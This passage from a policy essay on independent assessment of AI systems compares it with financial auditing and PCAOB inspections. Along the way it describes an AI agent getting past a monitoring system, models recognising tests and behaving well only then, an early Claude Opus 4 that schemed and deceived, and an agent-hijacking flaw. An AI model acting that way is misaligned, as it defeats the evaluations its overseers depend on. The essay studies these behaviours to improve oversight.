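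The same thing happens when the agent recognises that it is being tested. If it recognised 240 of the 300 runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 60 runs would be informative and the bound would be 5%. If it recognised all 300, there would be no bound, and running 30,000 more of the same tests would not help.

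## Reporting the findings and getting them acted on

An assessor that gave the server agent 300 ordinary tasks and saw no failures could report "no significant risk found". A customer couldn't tell from that phrase which version the assessor tested, what it would have counted as significant, or how long the result holds. The invented results of the same tests support a more useful conclusion:

> In March the assessor tested version 3.2 of the agent, with the permissions and filters that customers had on 1 March. The agent did not weaken security logging in any of 300 ordinary tasks. If customers' tasks resemble these, the true rate is below 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. The developer claims fewer than 1 in 1,000, but this test was too small to support that. The assessor then told the agent to get past the monitoring system. After the assessor had spent two weeks refining the prompts, the agent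 succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts, which refutes the developer's claim of fewer than 1 in 20. The success rate was still rising when the budget ran out. The developer refused access to its incident logs, so the assessor reached no conclusion about past incidents. One of the four team members believes the agent recognised most of the ordinary tasks as tests, and would raise the limit of 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. These conclusions lapse on 1 September, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or the monitoring system. Until the monitoring system passes a repeat test, customers should keep a copy of their logs where the agent can't reach it.

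With the vague version, an assessor that wanted to please the developer could have hidden the failed monitoring test by deciding that 12 in 100 was not "significant".

### What a usable report contains

| The report should state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, the model version and the date | Readers apply the result to a different system |
| Access requested, received and refused | Missing evidence looks like an absence of problems |
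| Methods, working days and number of attempts | A half-hearted search looks like a thorough one |
| Confidence, and what would change it | Readers treat a best guess as a proven result |
| Disagreement within the team, and the auditee's reply | A majority view looks unanimous |
| Financial and personal ties | Readers can't judge the assessor's independence |
| Changes the auditee asked for | Nobody knows whose wording they are reading |
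| Expiry conditions | An old conclusion covers a new model |
| Recommended actions, each with a deadline | Nobody has to respond |

A pass-or-fail verdict leaves little room to express how confident the assessor is. Auditors' reports on British companies used to be almost identical. But in its report on Rolls-Royce's 2013 accounts, KPMG also graded individual estimates, and called one "acceptable but mildly optimistic". An assessor of AI systems could grade each part of a developer's argument in the same way, and so criticise a weak part without having to reject the whole.

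Developers and assessors may also disagree about what a result means. After the Mythos 5 attack, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published their analyses on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models suspected they were being tested. A single agreed text might have left that disagreement out.

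### What the public thinks an audit guarantees

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors do. An ordinary audit gives "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement. It doesn't guarantee that the company is free of fraud or will survive the year.

Brenda Porter studied the gap between public expectations and auditors' performance in New Zealand. In 1993 she attributed about 16% of it to auditors who fell short of existing standards, 50% to standards that required less than the public could reasonably expect, and 34% to unreasonable expectations. Clearer reports mainly help correct unreasonable expectations. Women with PIP implants would have learned from a plainer certificate that nobody was required to check the gel routinely, but the implants would have been no safer.

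In the most prominent outside reviews of AI models so far, the experts did not test the current version for every serious danger and could not have stopped its release. People who hear that a model has been reviewed may assume otherwise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk that humans lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks third parties should concentrate for now on producing new evidence.

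That is a good argument against a signed verdict that a model is aligned, but it doesn't apply to everything an assessor examines. For example, whether the filters were running on a given day has a definite answer. A report should therefore separate the facts the assessor verified from its judgement of the risk, so that readers don't trust the judgement more because they trust the facts.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

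In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web noted. Anthropic supported the rating with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considered.

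METR's review of this section appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

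METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating for partly different reasons. METR's agreement rested partly on the limited capabilities of Anthropic's models, so it should weaken as the models become more capable, unless the other evidence improves. A board member who read only that METR agreed with the rating could wrongly conclude that METR had endorsed the safeguards.

Anthropic's redactions also made its safeguards look better in the public version than in the internal one. Some examples in the internal version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and readers of the public version couldn't have known this. An assessor should always have the right to say whether withheld material makes the case stronger or weaker, even if it can't describe the material.

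In its report, Anthropic had already conceded some of the weak points, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes. The two sides seem to disagree more about how much confidence is justified despite the uncertainty than about where the uncertainty lies. Anthropic had announced METR's closer access five days before the review came out, so the announcement was not a reply to the findings.

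### A year of agreeing with the conclusion

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times before, starting with a pilot in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the pilot as practice for possible future obligations. It concluded that the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible, and was published with an internal review and METR's review. METR had received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so it could see exactly what would be withheld from the public (METR, 2025).

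For its next review, in March 2026, METR (2026) examined two successive drafts of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published a separate review of each, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. This is a good way to show what changed between drafts. If an assessor publishes only its final review, a developer can correct an embarrassing mistake and appear never to have made it.

Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the argument relied on a staff survey with too few participants and questions that were not detailed enough. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer can matter a great deal in a small survey, because a single employee may have seen the model do something that colleagues have not. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked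 the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR published an updated review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

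METR had much better access for the November review and again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. The dispute was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was arithmetically defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

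In May, October and November, METR accepted a reassuring conclusion while criticising the case for it. The models may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever the quality of Anthropic's arguments. Or METR may have found it easier to criticise the reasoning than to reject the rating, because it depends on access. We can't tell from these reviews which explanation is right. METR's agreement would be more informative if METR wrote down its own estimate of the risk before reading the next report.

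### Who controls publication

Developers' powers over outside reports have varied widely, even for a single assessor.

| Assessment | The developer's power | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | Staff had to approve METR's post | That this condition existed |
| Pilot with four developers, early 2026 | Redaction | Where redacted information mattered to its conclusions |
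| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto, and redaction of any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed no conclusions |
| Anthropic's research section, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Which redactions mattered to its conclusions |

OpenAI described its general terms for outside assessors in November 2025. They sign confidentiality agreements and can publish after the company has reviewed their drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check can catch assessors' mistakes, but a developer can also use it to dispute every unfavourable adjective. The contract should therefore let the assessor reject a correction and print the developer's objection beside the disputed passage.

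In October 2026, METR made small changes to its wording and part of its method at Anthropic's request. Since METR disclosed this and the veto, a reader can be fairly confident that Anthropic did not rewrite the review. It is harder to know which reports a veto has kept from being published. Suppose four of every ten reviews find serious fault and developers block half of those. Only two of the eight published reviews would then find serious fault, so readers would think the rate was 25% when it was actually 40%. An assessor may also soften a draft in advance to avoid a veto, and no redaction statement would reveal that.

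The terms for publishing findings are improving. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR's staff inside Anthropic can publish their conclusions, apart from some sensitive findings, without a company veto. For the November review, METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. But these terms were agreed between one developer and one assessor, and Anthropic itself said in September that no standards yet existed for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

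A sound contract would give the developer perhaps ten working days to point out errors and mark secrets of the types listed in the contract, but no veto over the report. An independent mediator would settle any disagreement about a redaction, and the assessor would publish on schedule with the disputed passage left blank. In Illinois, the new state law's rules on publication and redaction would take priority.

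### What to publish and what to hold back

Cotra makes the strongest case for publishing as much evidence as possible. Developers rarely share technical details with competitors in private, so they learn from one another's safety work mainly through publication. Publishing the evidence also lets scientists outside the industry form their own views. And it exposes lenient assessors, who are hard to tell from strict ones if they publish only a verdict.

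Publishing some details would do more harm than good, however. A prompt that gets past a filter on biological weapons may work on several companies' models, so a fix by one developer does not make it safe to publish. Descriptions of monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model later trained on the text, avoid detection. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

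Computer security has a useful precedent for repairable flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. The deadline gives the maker time to protect its users and a reason not to delay. An AI assessor could announce a serious weakness at once, then publish the technique after the repair or the deadline, unless publishing would still help attackers elsewhere.

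If some information must stay private longer, the assessor can write two reports, as auditors already do for companies that store data for others. A SOC 2 report describes the auditor's security tests in detail and is for customers who agree to keep the report confidential. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version for anyone. For an AI system, the public report should contain everything in the table of contents above, with numbers wherever possible. The full report would add the attack prompts, the transcripts and the description of the safeguards.

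Directors need the full report because they can question the executives who decide on a release. But directors also have a duty to the company and might not pass on an unfavourable report. A regulator, or a government institute where no regulator exists, should therefore receive the same text at the same time. The assessor should sign both the full report and the public version, and confirm that the public version is no more reassuring. Under that rule, an assessor could not have signed a public statement that the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of two without adding that it could plausibly be higher.

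Too much secrecy can also prevent an assessor from checking its own work. METR (2026) reported that after a researcher tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, the company received the 26-page account, while some METR staff received a redacted version. At least one colleague who takes no part in the testing should be able to read the complete findings before the assessor endorses them.

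### From a finding to a consequence

A report can be clear, public and correct and still have no effect. The evidence on whether outside findings have changed what developers do is mixed, and it often comes only from the developers themselves.

The best-documented changes made in response to assessors' findings are repairs. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The Center published its own account of the discovery, so OpenAI's word isn't the only evidence that the finding led to the repair.

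Other repairs are harder to confirm. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had restructured its safeguards because of an attack that government testers discovered, but outsiders could not inspect the old design or the new one. METR reported that some of the weaknesses its researcher found in Anthropic's monitoring had since been patched. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

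Showing that an outside finding changed a release is even harder. In spring 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version in May and said it had largely fixed the problem. The company might have made the same changes without Apollo's advice, since its own staff had noticed similar behaviour in the early version and developers routinely keep training a model after early tests.

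Several causes also overlapped in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes made in the month after two sets of incidents, one that Anthropic disclosed itself and one that the UK AI Security Institute reported. Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI said they had slowed some training to improve safety after a wave of such incidents. The institute's report may have contributed, but the companies had found enough problems in their own records to act without it.

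Regulators have acted on outside evidence at least once. In January 2026, researchers and users documented that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing sexualised images of real people on request. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and the company restricted the feature. Anyone with an account could see these harms. A regulator would find it much harder to act on a weakness known only to an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement. Insurers could respond to such a finding by raising the premium or excluding the risk from coverage, but there seems to be no published case of an insurer doing so over an advanced model.

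An assessor's findings may often lead to nothing. METR could not require Anthropic to strengthen its case after the October review, and SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. That is true, but financial auditors can't close a company either. Their refusal to sign a company's accounts matters because investors respond to it, as Wirecard's did. AI assessors need someone who will respond to their findings in the same way, and this is best arranged before the tests, when nobody knows whom the results will embarrass.

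The contract could require, for example, that if the server agent gets past the monitor in more than 1 in 20 attempts, the developer won't offer it to new customers until a repeat test succeeds. A named executive could override this only by giving written reasons to the board and any regulator. For each serious finding, the assessor would publish the date it told the developer, the developer's decision and the result of the repeat test. After a few years, outsiders could calculate the share of findings that led to a confirmed repair. This share is the third factor in the chance that an assessment leads to action, and nobody can currently estimate it.

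The assessor has to run the repeat test itself, because the developer may have blocked little more than the exact prompts in the report. It should spend another two weeks looking for new ways past the improved monitor. If the agent then fails in all 60 independent attempts, that is just enough to support the developer's original claim.

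## Inspecting the assessors' own work

People who rely on an assessor's report rarely see the work behind it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, examines some of their audit work, and publishes a report on each inspection. Nobody inspects AI assessors in this way yet, and the PCAOB's record is the best guide to how someone might.

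### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

Every year the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) explains how it chose 64 of EY's audits to review. Inspectors picked 48 mainly because the accounts seemed likely to contain serious errors, and 12 at random. Another four went to a team that studies current concerns, such as audit work outsourced to offshore centres. The inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which record its tests and reasoning, but only for parts of each audit, usually the most difficult ones.

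An audit goes into Part I.A of the inspection report if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits listed there. The firm sees a draft and has 30 days to object before the board finalises the report. The board's criticisms of the firm's quality control go in another part of the report, but by law they stay secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months.

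A deficiency means the auditor lacked evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. EY's failure to ask Wirecard's supposed bank about its balances would have been a deficiency even if the money had existed. PCAOB inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see only the auditor's file and the company's public statements. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) says that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The Center represents the audit profession, so it has an interest in making deficiencies sound minor. When an auditor skips a test, the accounts usually turn out to be right, but the auditor can't know in advance when they won't.

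The combined deficiency rate for the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The table also includes figures for the next two firms from the same source, and figures for other groups from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The last row covers audits of broker-dealers, the firms that trade shares for customers, and comes from *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

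| Auditors | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 48% | 33% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| Auditors of broker-dealers | Over 75% | 66% |

Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so these rates don't describe the average audit. In 2025, inspectors found no deficient audits among the 12 from EY and 12 from KPMG that they chose at random, but 24 audits are too few to rule out a true deficiency rate of nearly 12%.

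### Why EY's improvement was probably not luck

The PCAOB found 18 deficient audits among the 64 it inspected at EY in 2024, and three among 64 in 2025. That makes 21 deficient audits out of 128. If nothing had changed between the two years, each of the 21 was equally likely to fall in either year, so 2025 should have had ten or eleven. The chance of three or fewer is

P = Σ C(64, k) × C(64, 21 − k) ÷ C(128, 21), for k = 0 to 3

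where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is about 0.00027, or 1 in 3,600. EY had the largest fall of the four firms, which makes it a slightly unfair example, but even after multiplying by four to allow for this, the chance is only about 1 in 900.

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, calculates the probability of such results occurring by luck as 1 in 6,000 for EY and 1 in 14,000 for the four firms together. Such calculations make luck an unlikely explanation, but they can't show whether the audits or the inspections changed.

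### Better audits, easier selections or softer inspectors

EY says the result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. EY had a strong reason to improve after a rate of 37% in 2023, and all four firms had already done better in 2024. But EY's account doesn't show which changes mattered, and the PCAOB's chair said in October 2026 that the board was still trying to identify the causes.

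The deficiency rate could also fall if inspectors selected easier audits. The PCAOB warns that it looks at a different mix of audits each year and that its results are not necessarily comparable. At EY, however, the split between risky, random and specialist selections was the same in both years. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) shows the same for KPMG. Inspectors at EY also examined revenue, a common source of deficiencies, about as often in both years. They found nine deficient audits out of 44 in 2024 and one out of 42 in 2025. They could still have chosen less difficult companies within each group, since published information would not show this.

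Kramer suspects that the PCAOB became softer. According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, its chair, Erica Williams, left on 22 July 2025, and George Botic served as acting chair until Demetrios Logothetis took over on 10 February 2026 with two new board members. In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases about audits before Williams left and only five afterwards. Part of that drop may reflect timing, as it completed only ten in the second half of 2024.

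The dates on the inspection reports are odd too. In 2025 all four firms' reports carried the same date. In 2026 the board dated Deloitte's and KPMG's reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, then published them all in August. Kramer thinks that some firms may have persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, which oversees it, to remove findings. Logothetis and the chair's chief of staff both used to work at EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. Kramer admits that this theory is speculation based on other speculation.

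The good results were known before the new board arrived, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that it produced them by withdrawing findings. Botic said on 25 September 2025 that the largest firms' deficiency rates were certain to fall again (Ho, 2025, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reported that EY forecast a rate below 10% a week later, which would mean at most six deficient audits out of 64. Unless EY was already counting on getting findings withdrawn, the new board can account for no more than about three of the 15 fewer deficient audits.

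Favouritism towards the largest firms also does not explain why small American firms improved. The fall looks less extraordinary over a longer period. Kramer's trend lines, which predicted a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, start in 2022 or later, when the rate was at its peak of 26%. Ho gives the rate for 2020 as only 12%.

But the rate more than doubled in two years and later fell by two-thirds in two more, so it may partly measure how strict the inspectors are. They did much of their 2025 work while the PCAOB's future was in doubt, because the House of Representatives had passed a bill to abolish it. The Senate dropped the idea. An inspector under that pressure might let a borderline case pass without being told to. The audits probably did improve, but the published figures can't show how much of the fall from 20% to 8% is due to better audits.

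### Evidence that would settle the question

Each explanation predicts something different about evidence that the PCAOB, the firms or Congress could obtain.

| Evidence | If audits improved | If selections got easier | If inspectors got softer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors re-grade files from both years without knowing the year | 2025 files do better | 2025 files do better | Both years do equally well |
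| Deficiency rate in a large random sample | Falls | Stays the same | Falls |
| Later corrections to the accounts, across all the firm's clients | Become rarer | No change | No change |
| Draft findings compared with final reports | Match | Match | May differ, if the board removed findings |

Re-grading would be the most useful because it would show whether inspectors had become more lenient. A large random sample would then show whether the audits themselves had improved or inspectors had merely picked easier ones. Corrections to accounts are too rare to help quickly. If only one inspected audit in 312 leads to a correction, even a doubling of that rate would be undetectable in a single firm's 64 audits, so researchers would have to follow all the firm's clients for several years.

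Comparing drafts with final reports would be cheaper. The law keeps the drafts from the public, but a firm may show its own to its audit clients' audit committees. Kramer suggests those committees ask what changed and why.

A second regulator can also check the first. Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, reports that the PCAOB found no significant deficiencies at two Canadian firms and that Canada's own regulator had reached similar conclusions. This is mild evidence against general leniency, but the PCAOB had inspected only eight audits across the two firms.

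Comparisons with earlier years may soon become harder because the PCAOB's new board plans to focus on firms' systems of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits. Logothetis also wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessment of its risky clients when choosing what to examine, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That could direct inspectors to real problems, and Logothetis says it might lead to more inspections of individual audits, but it would also give firms some influence over which audits inspectors see.

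### How KPMG got the inspection list

Inspection works best when firms don't know which audits the inspectors will choose. After KPMG had done badly in inspections for several years, some of its senior staff began getting that information in advance.

Prosecutors said a PCAOB inspection leader passed on confidential plans and, after joining KPMG in 2015, kept getting them from a former colleague. The colleague later supplied the complete list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2017, according to the Justice Department's *Former KPMG Executive and Former PCAOB Employee Convicted*. KPMG staff used such lists to review audits they had already finished. The SEC charged the firm with altering past work, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

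The scheme came to light because a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on the list and reported it to her supervisor. The PCAOB's own controls don't seem to have caught it.

The criminal cases later collapsed. According to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, an appeal court had ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans were not "property", which the fraud charges required, and the government conceded that its evidence was insufficient. In February 2024 a judge vacated the convictions of a former KPMG executive and a former PCAOB employee (Jarvis, 2024, *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated*). Others who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions thrown out. KPMG's settlement still stood. The PCAOB separately fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved (PCAOB, 2022).

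An organisation that inspects AI assessors would be at least as exposed to conflicts of interest, because its staff would come from the same small field as the assessors and many would expect to work for an assessor later.

### Cheating on professional exams

The same settlement covered cheating by KPMG's auditors on internal training exams, some of which the SEC had required after earlier failures. Staff shared answers, and some found that they could lower the pass mark by changing a number in a web address. A few passed with under 25% of their answers correct.

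EY also paid $100 million, in 2022, after some of its auditors cheated on the ethics exams for their accounting licences and the firm withheld evidence of this from the SEC. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for widespread sharing of exam answers.

Cheating on a training exam shows that people whose work depends on honesty will cheat on a test they regard as a formality. A firm's training records may therefore be poor evidence of competence, though the cheating doesn't prove that anyone's audits were bad. An AI assessor's staff should take any important exam under outside supervision, with questions that change each time.

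### Whether inspection improves audits

Several studies suggest that inspection makes auditors stricter, though they measure audit quality only indirectly. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of US-listed foreign companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries that refused them. Auditors who faced inspection reported more weaknesses in companies' financial controls and gave more warnings that a company might fail. The countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways too, but Lamoreaux found no such gap in the auditors' reporting before inspections began.

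Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) compared the same audit firms over time. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm later judged more clients' controls inadequate. Some of these clients had misstated accounts, so the auditors were not simply becoming harsher with everyone. The auditors also charged more, which suggests they were doing extra work.

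Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) studied how investors responded to PCAOB oversight, which reached companies at different times depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings after oversight reached it, as you would expect if investors had come to trust the figures more. But investors can be wrong about audits, as Wirecard's were.

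None of these results shows how many bad audits were prevented. A study of workplace safety gives a clearer effect size because California chose some workplaces for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that could have been chosen but weren't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces than at the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Safety inspectors look for physical hazards that an employer can remove, so the effect on AI assessors could be larger or smaller. An inspection body for AI should choose some assessments at random from the start, partly so that researchers can measure that effect.

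### An inspection scheme for AI assessors

The simplest protection against a leaked inspection list is to choose which assessments to inspect only after assessors can no longer change their work. Each assessor would deposit a sealed copy of its evidence with an outside custodian on the day it signs its report. The inspection body would then choose assessments using a public random number drawn after the deposit, such as a lottery result. It could add others that look risky, but it should select these after the deposit too and report the two groups separately. If KPMG's auditors had deposited sealed files, inspectors could have compared them with the revised ones.

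AI assessors do far fewer assessments than accounting firms do audits, so a deficiency rate for any one assessor would mean little. If an assessor's work was deficient 28% of the time, which was EY's rate in 2024, and the body inspected six of its assessments, there would be about a 14% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.72⁶ ≈ 0.14). The body should therefore inspect at least one assessment by each assessor every year, pool the results over several years, and describe each fault instead of relying on the percentage.

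Inspectors need to retest the model as well as read the assessor's file. PCAOB inspectors can't look at a company's books, but AI inspectors could go back to the model. The developer would keep the tested version available for a year, and the inspectors would repeat perhaps a tenth of the tests. Repeating them exactly would show whether the assessor recorded its results honestly, and spending a few days trying new ways to elicit the model's capabilities would show whether the assessor gave up too early. If the inspectors find the model more dangerous than the assessor did, they should find out why before they call the assessment deficient, since the assessor may have had less time or worse access.

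The inspectors should also plant faults in live work. With the developer's help, they could add a premature release approval to the records the assessor receives. Unlike a competence test, this would show what the assessor notices during routine work. The inspectors must reveal the fault before the assessor publishes, to keep it out of the public report.

The dispute over EY's results suggests a check on the inspectors. Each year they could re-grade ten old files, mixed in with the new ones, with the dates and assessors' names removed. If files that failed three years ago now pass, the inspectors have become more lenient. The PCAOB could settle much of its dispute this way, but it would be easier to include the check from the beginning than to add it once people suspect the results.

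The body should publish its results for each assessor by name. It should also publish how many findings it withdrew after the assessor objected, and why it withdrew each one. The PCAOB keeps criticisms of quality control secret for 12 months, which would be too long here because a developer may release several models in that time relying on a flawed assessor's reports. Sixty days would give the assessor time to correct most problems. The body could withhold details that would help an attacker, but it should still disclose that it found a serious fault.

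Finally, the body needs the power to stop an assessor from taking new work. In 2025, the PCAOB temporarily or permanently revoked the registration of about one in five of the firms it disciplined, according to Cornerstone Research. There are so few AI assessors that suspending one completely could leave some models unassessed. A suspension could instead cover one subject, so an assessor that missed an obvious biological danger could still examine company records. The body should also re-examine the assessor's recent reports on that subject, since people may still be relying on them.

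### The proposal for a PCAOB for AI

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues drew on financial auditing and other fields to argue that AI auditors need a body to accredit and oversee them. A version modelled on the PCAOB would register assessors, set minimum standards, run inspections like those above and discipline assessors that fail them. A compulsory levy on developers would fund it. The proposal faces four main objections.

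A body that inspects AI assessors could start much smaller than the PCAOB, whose levy on listed companies and brokers is $306 million a year, according to Ellis. A staff of fifteen would cost about $7 million a year at AVERI's planned cost per head. If they oversaw 20 assessments a year, that would be $350,000 for each, or about a third of the price of a $1 million audit. This would be a heavy burden on a small non-profit assessor, so there is good reason to charge the developers instead. The cost per assessment should fall as the number of assessments grows.

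Capture is a more serious objection, and the PCAOB's recent history supports it. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members within about a year, and Ellis reports that its budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Outsiders can no longer be sure that this didn't affect the 2025 results. An AI inspection body would be in a similar position if ministers who wanted to help the industry appointed its board. Fixing its levy for several years and staggering board members' terms would make it harder to put sudden pressure on the body. Staff should have to wait two years before joining an assessor they have inspected. The best protection is probably to let another body, such as a government institute or a foreign regulator, repeat a few inspections each year and publish any disagreement.

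The shortage of assessors is the hardest problem to solve quickly. Every expert who becomes an inspector leaves one fewer to test models, and demanding inspections may drive some assessors out. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The firms that left were generally worse than those that stayed, and their clients seem to have got stricter auditors afterwards. American accounting had enough firms to absorb that loss, but AI assessment has too few good assessors to lose even five. A small specialist might leave because of the paperwork even if its tests were excellent.

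The body could begin by inspecting only assessments of the most advanced models. People who don't test models could do much of the inspecting. A retired auditor, for example, can check whether the evidence in a file supports the conclusion, which leaves the few technical experts free to repeat tests. The body could also borrow an expert from one assessor for a few weeks to inspect another, as long as the two don't compete for the same contracts.

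Standards may also fall behind the technology. In 2010 the PCAOB proposed new rules on how auditors should confirm a company's cash and debts with outsiders, the check that EY skipped at Wirecard. The new standard applies only to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. A body that took 15 years to revise a rule for testing AI models would be enforcing methods that no longer worked.

Standards are best written about duties instead of test methods, because the duties would still apply when the technology changes. An assessor would have to state in advance what result would refute the developer's claim, keep a record of every failed test and justify the effort it put into elicitation. It would choose its own methods and write them into its plan, and the inspectors would judge whether a competent team would have chosen them at the time. This discretion would give the inspectors more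 room to be lenient, so the yearly re-grading of old files would be more important.

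## Applying the new laws on AI auditors to a candidate firm

No government has yet set up a body to inspect AI assessors, but in 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on who may audit AI developers and on what terms. The European Union already had a code with its own criteria for outside evaluators. This section applies these rules to a hypothetical firm to show what kind of firm would qualify.

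The candidate is a large accounting firm that wants to audit an AI developer for $1 million. It already earns $3 million a year from advising the developer on its finance systems, and last year it helped design the procedure for approving a new model's release. Nobody at the firm can test a model for dangerous capabilities, so it plans to pay a small non-profit to do this. A tenth of the non-profit's $5 million annual budget is free model use that the developer gives it for unrelated research.

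### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the safety laws of California and New York because it requires an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The House had passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each company hires its own auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts on the safety of such models. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The company and the auditor can't have a financial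 interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

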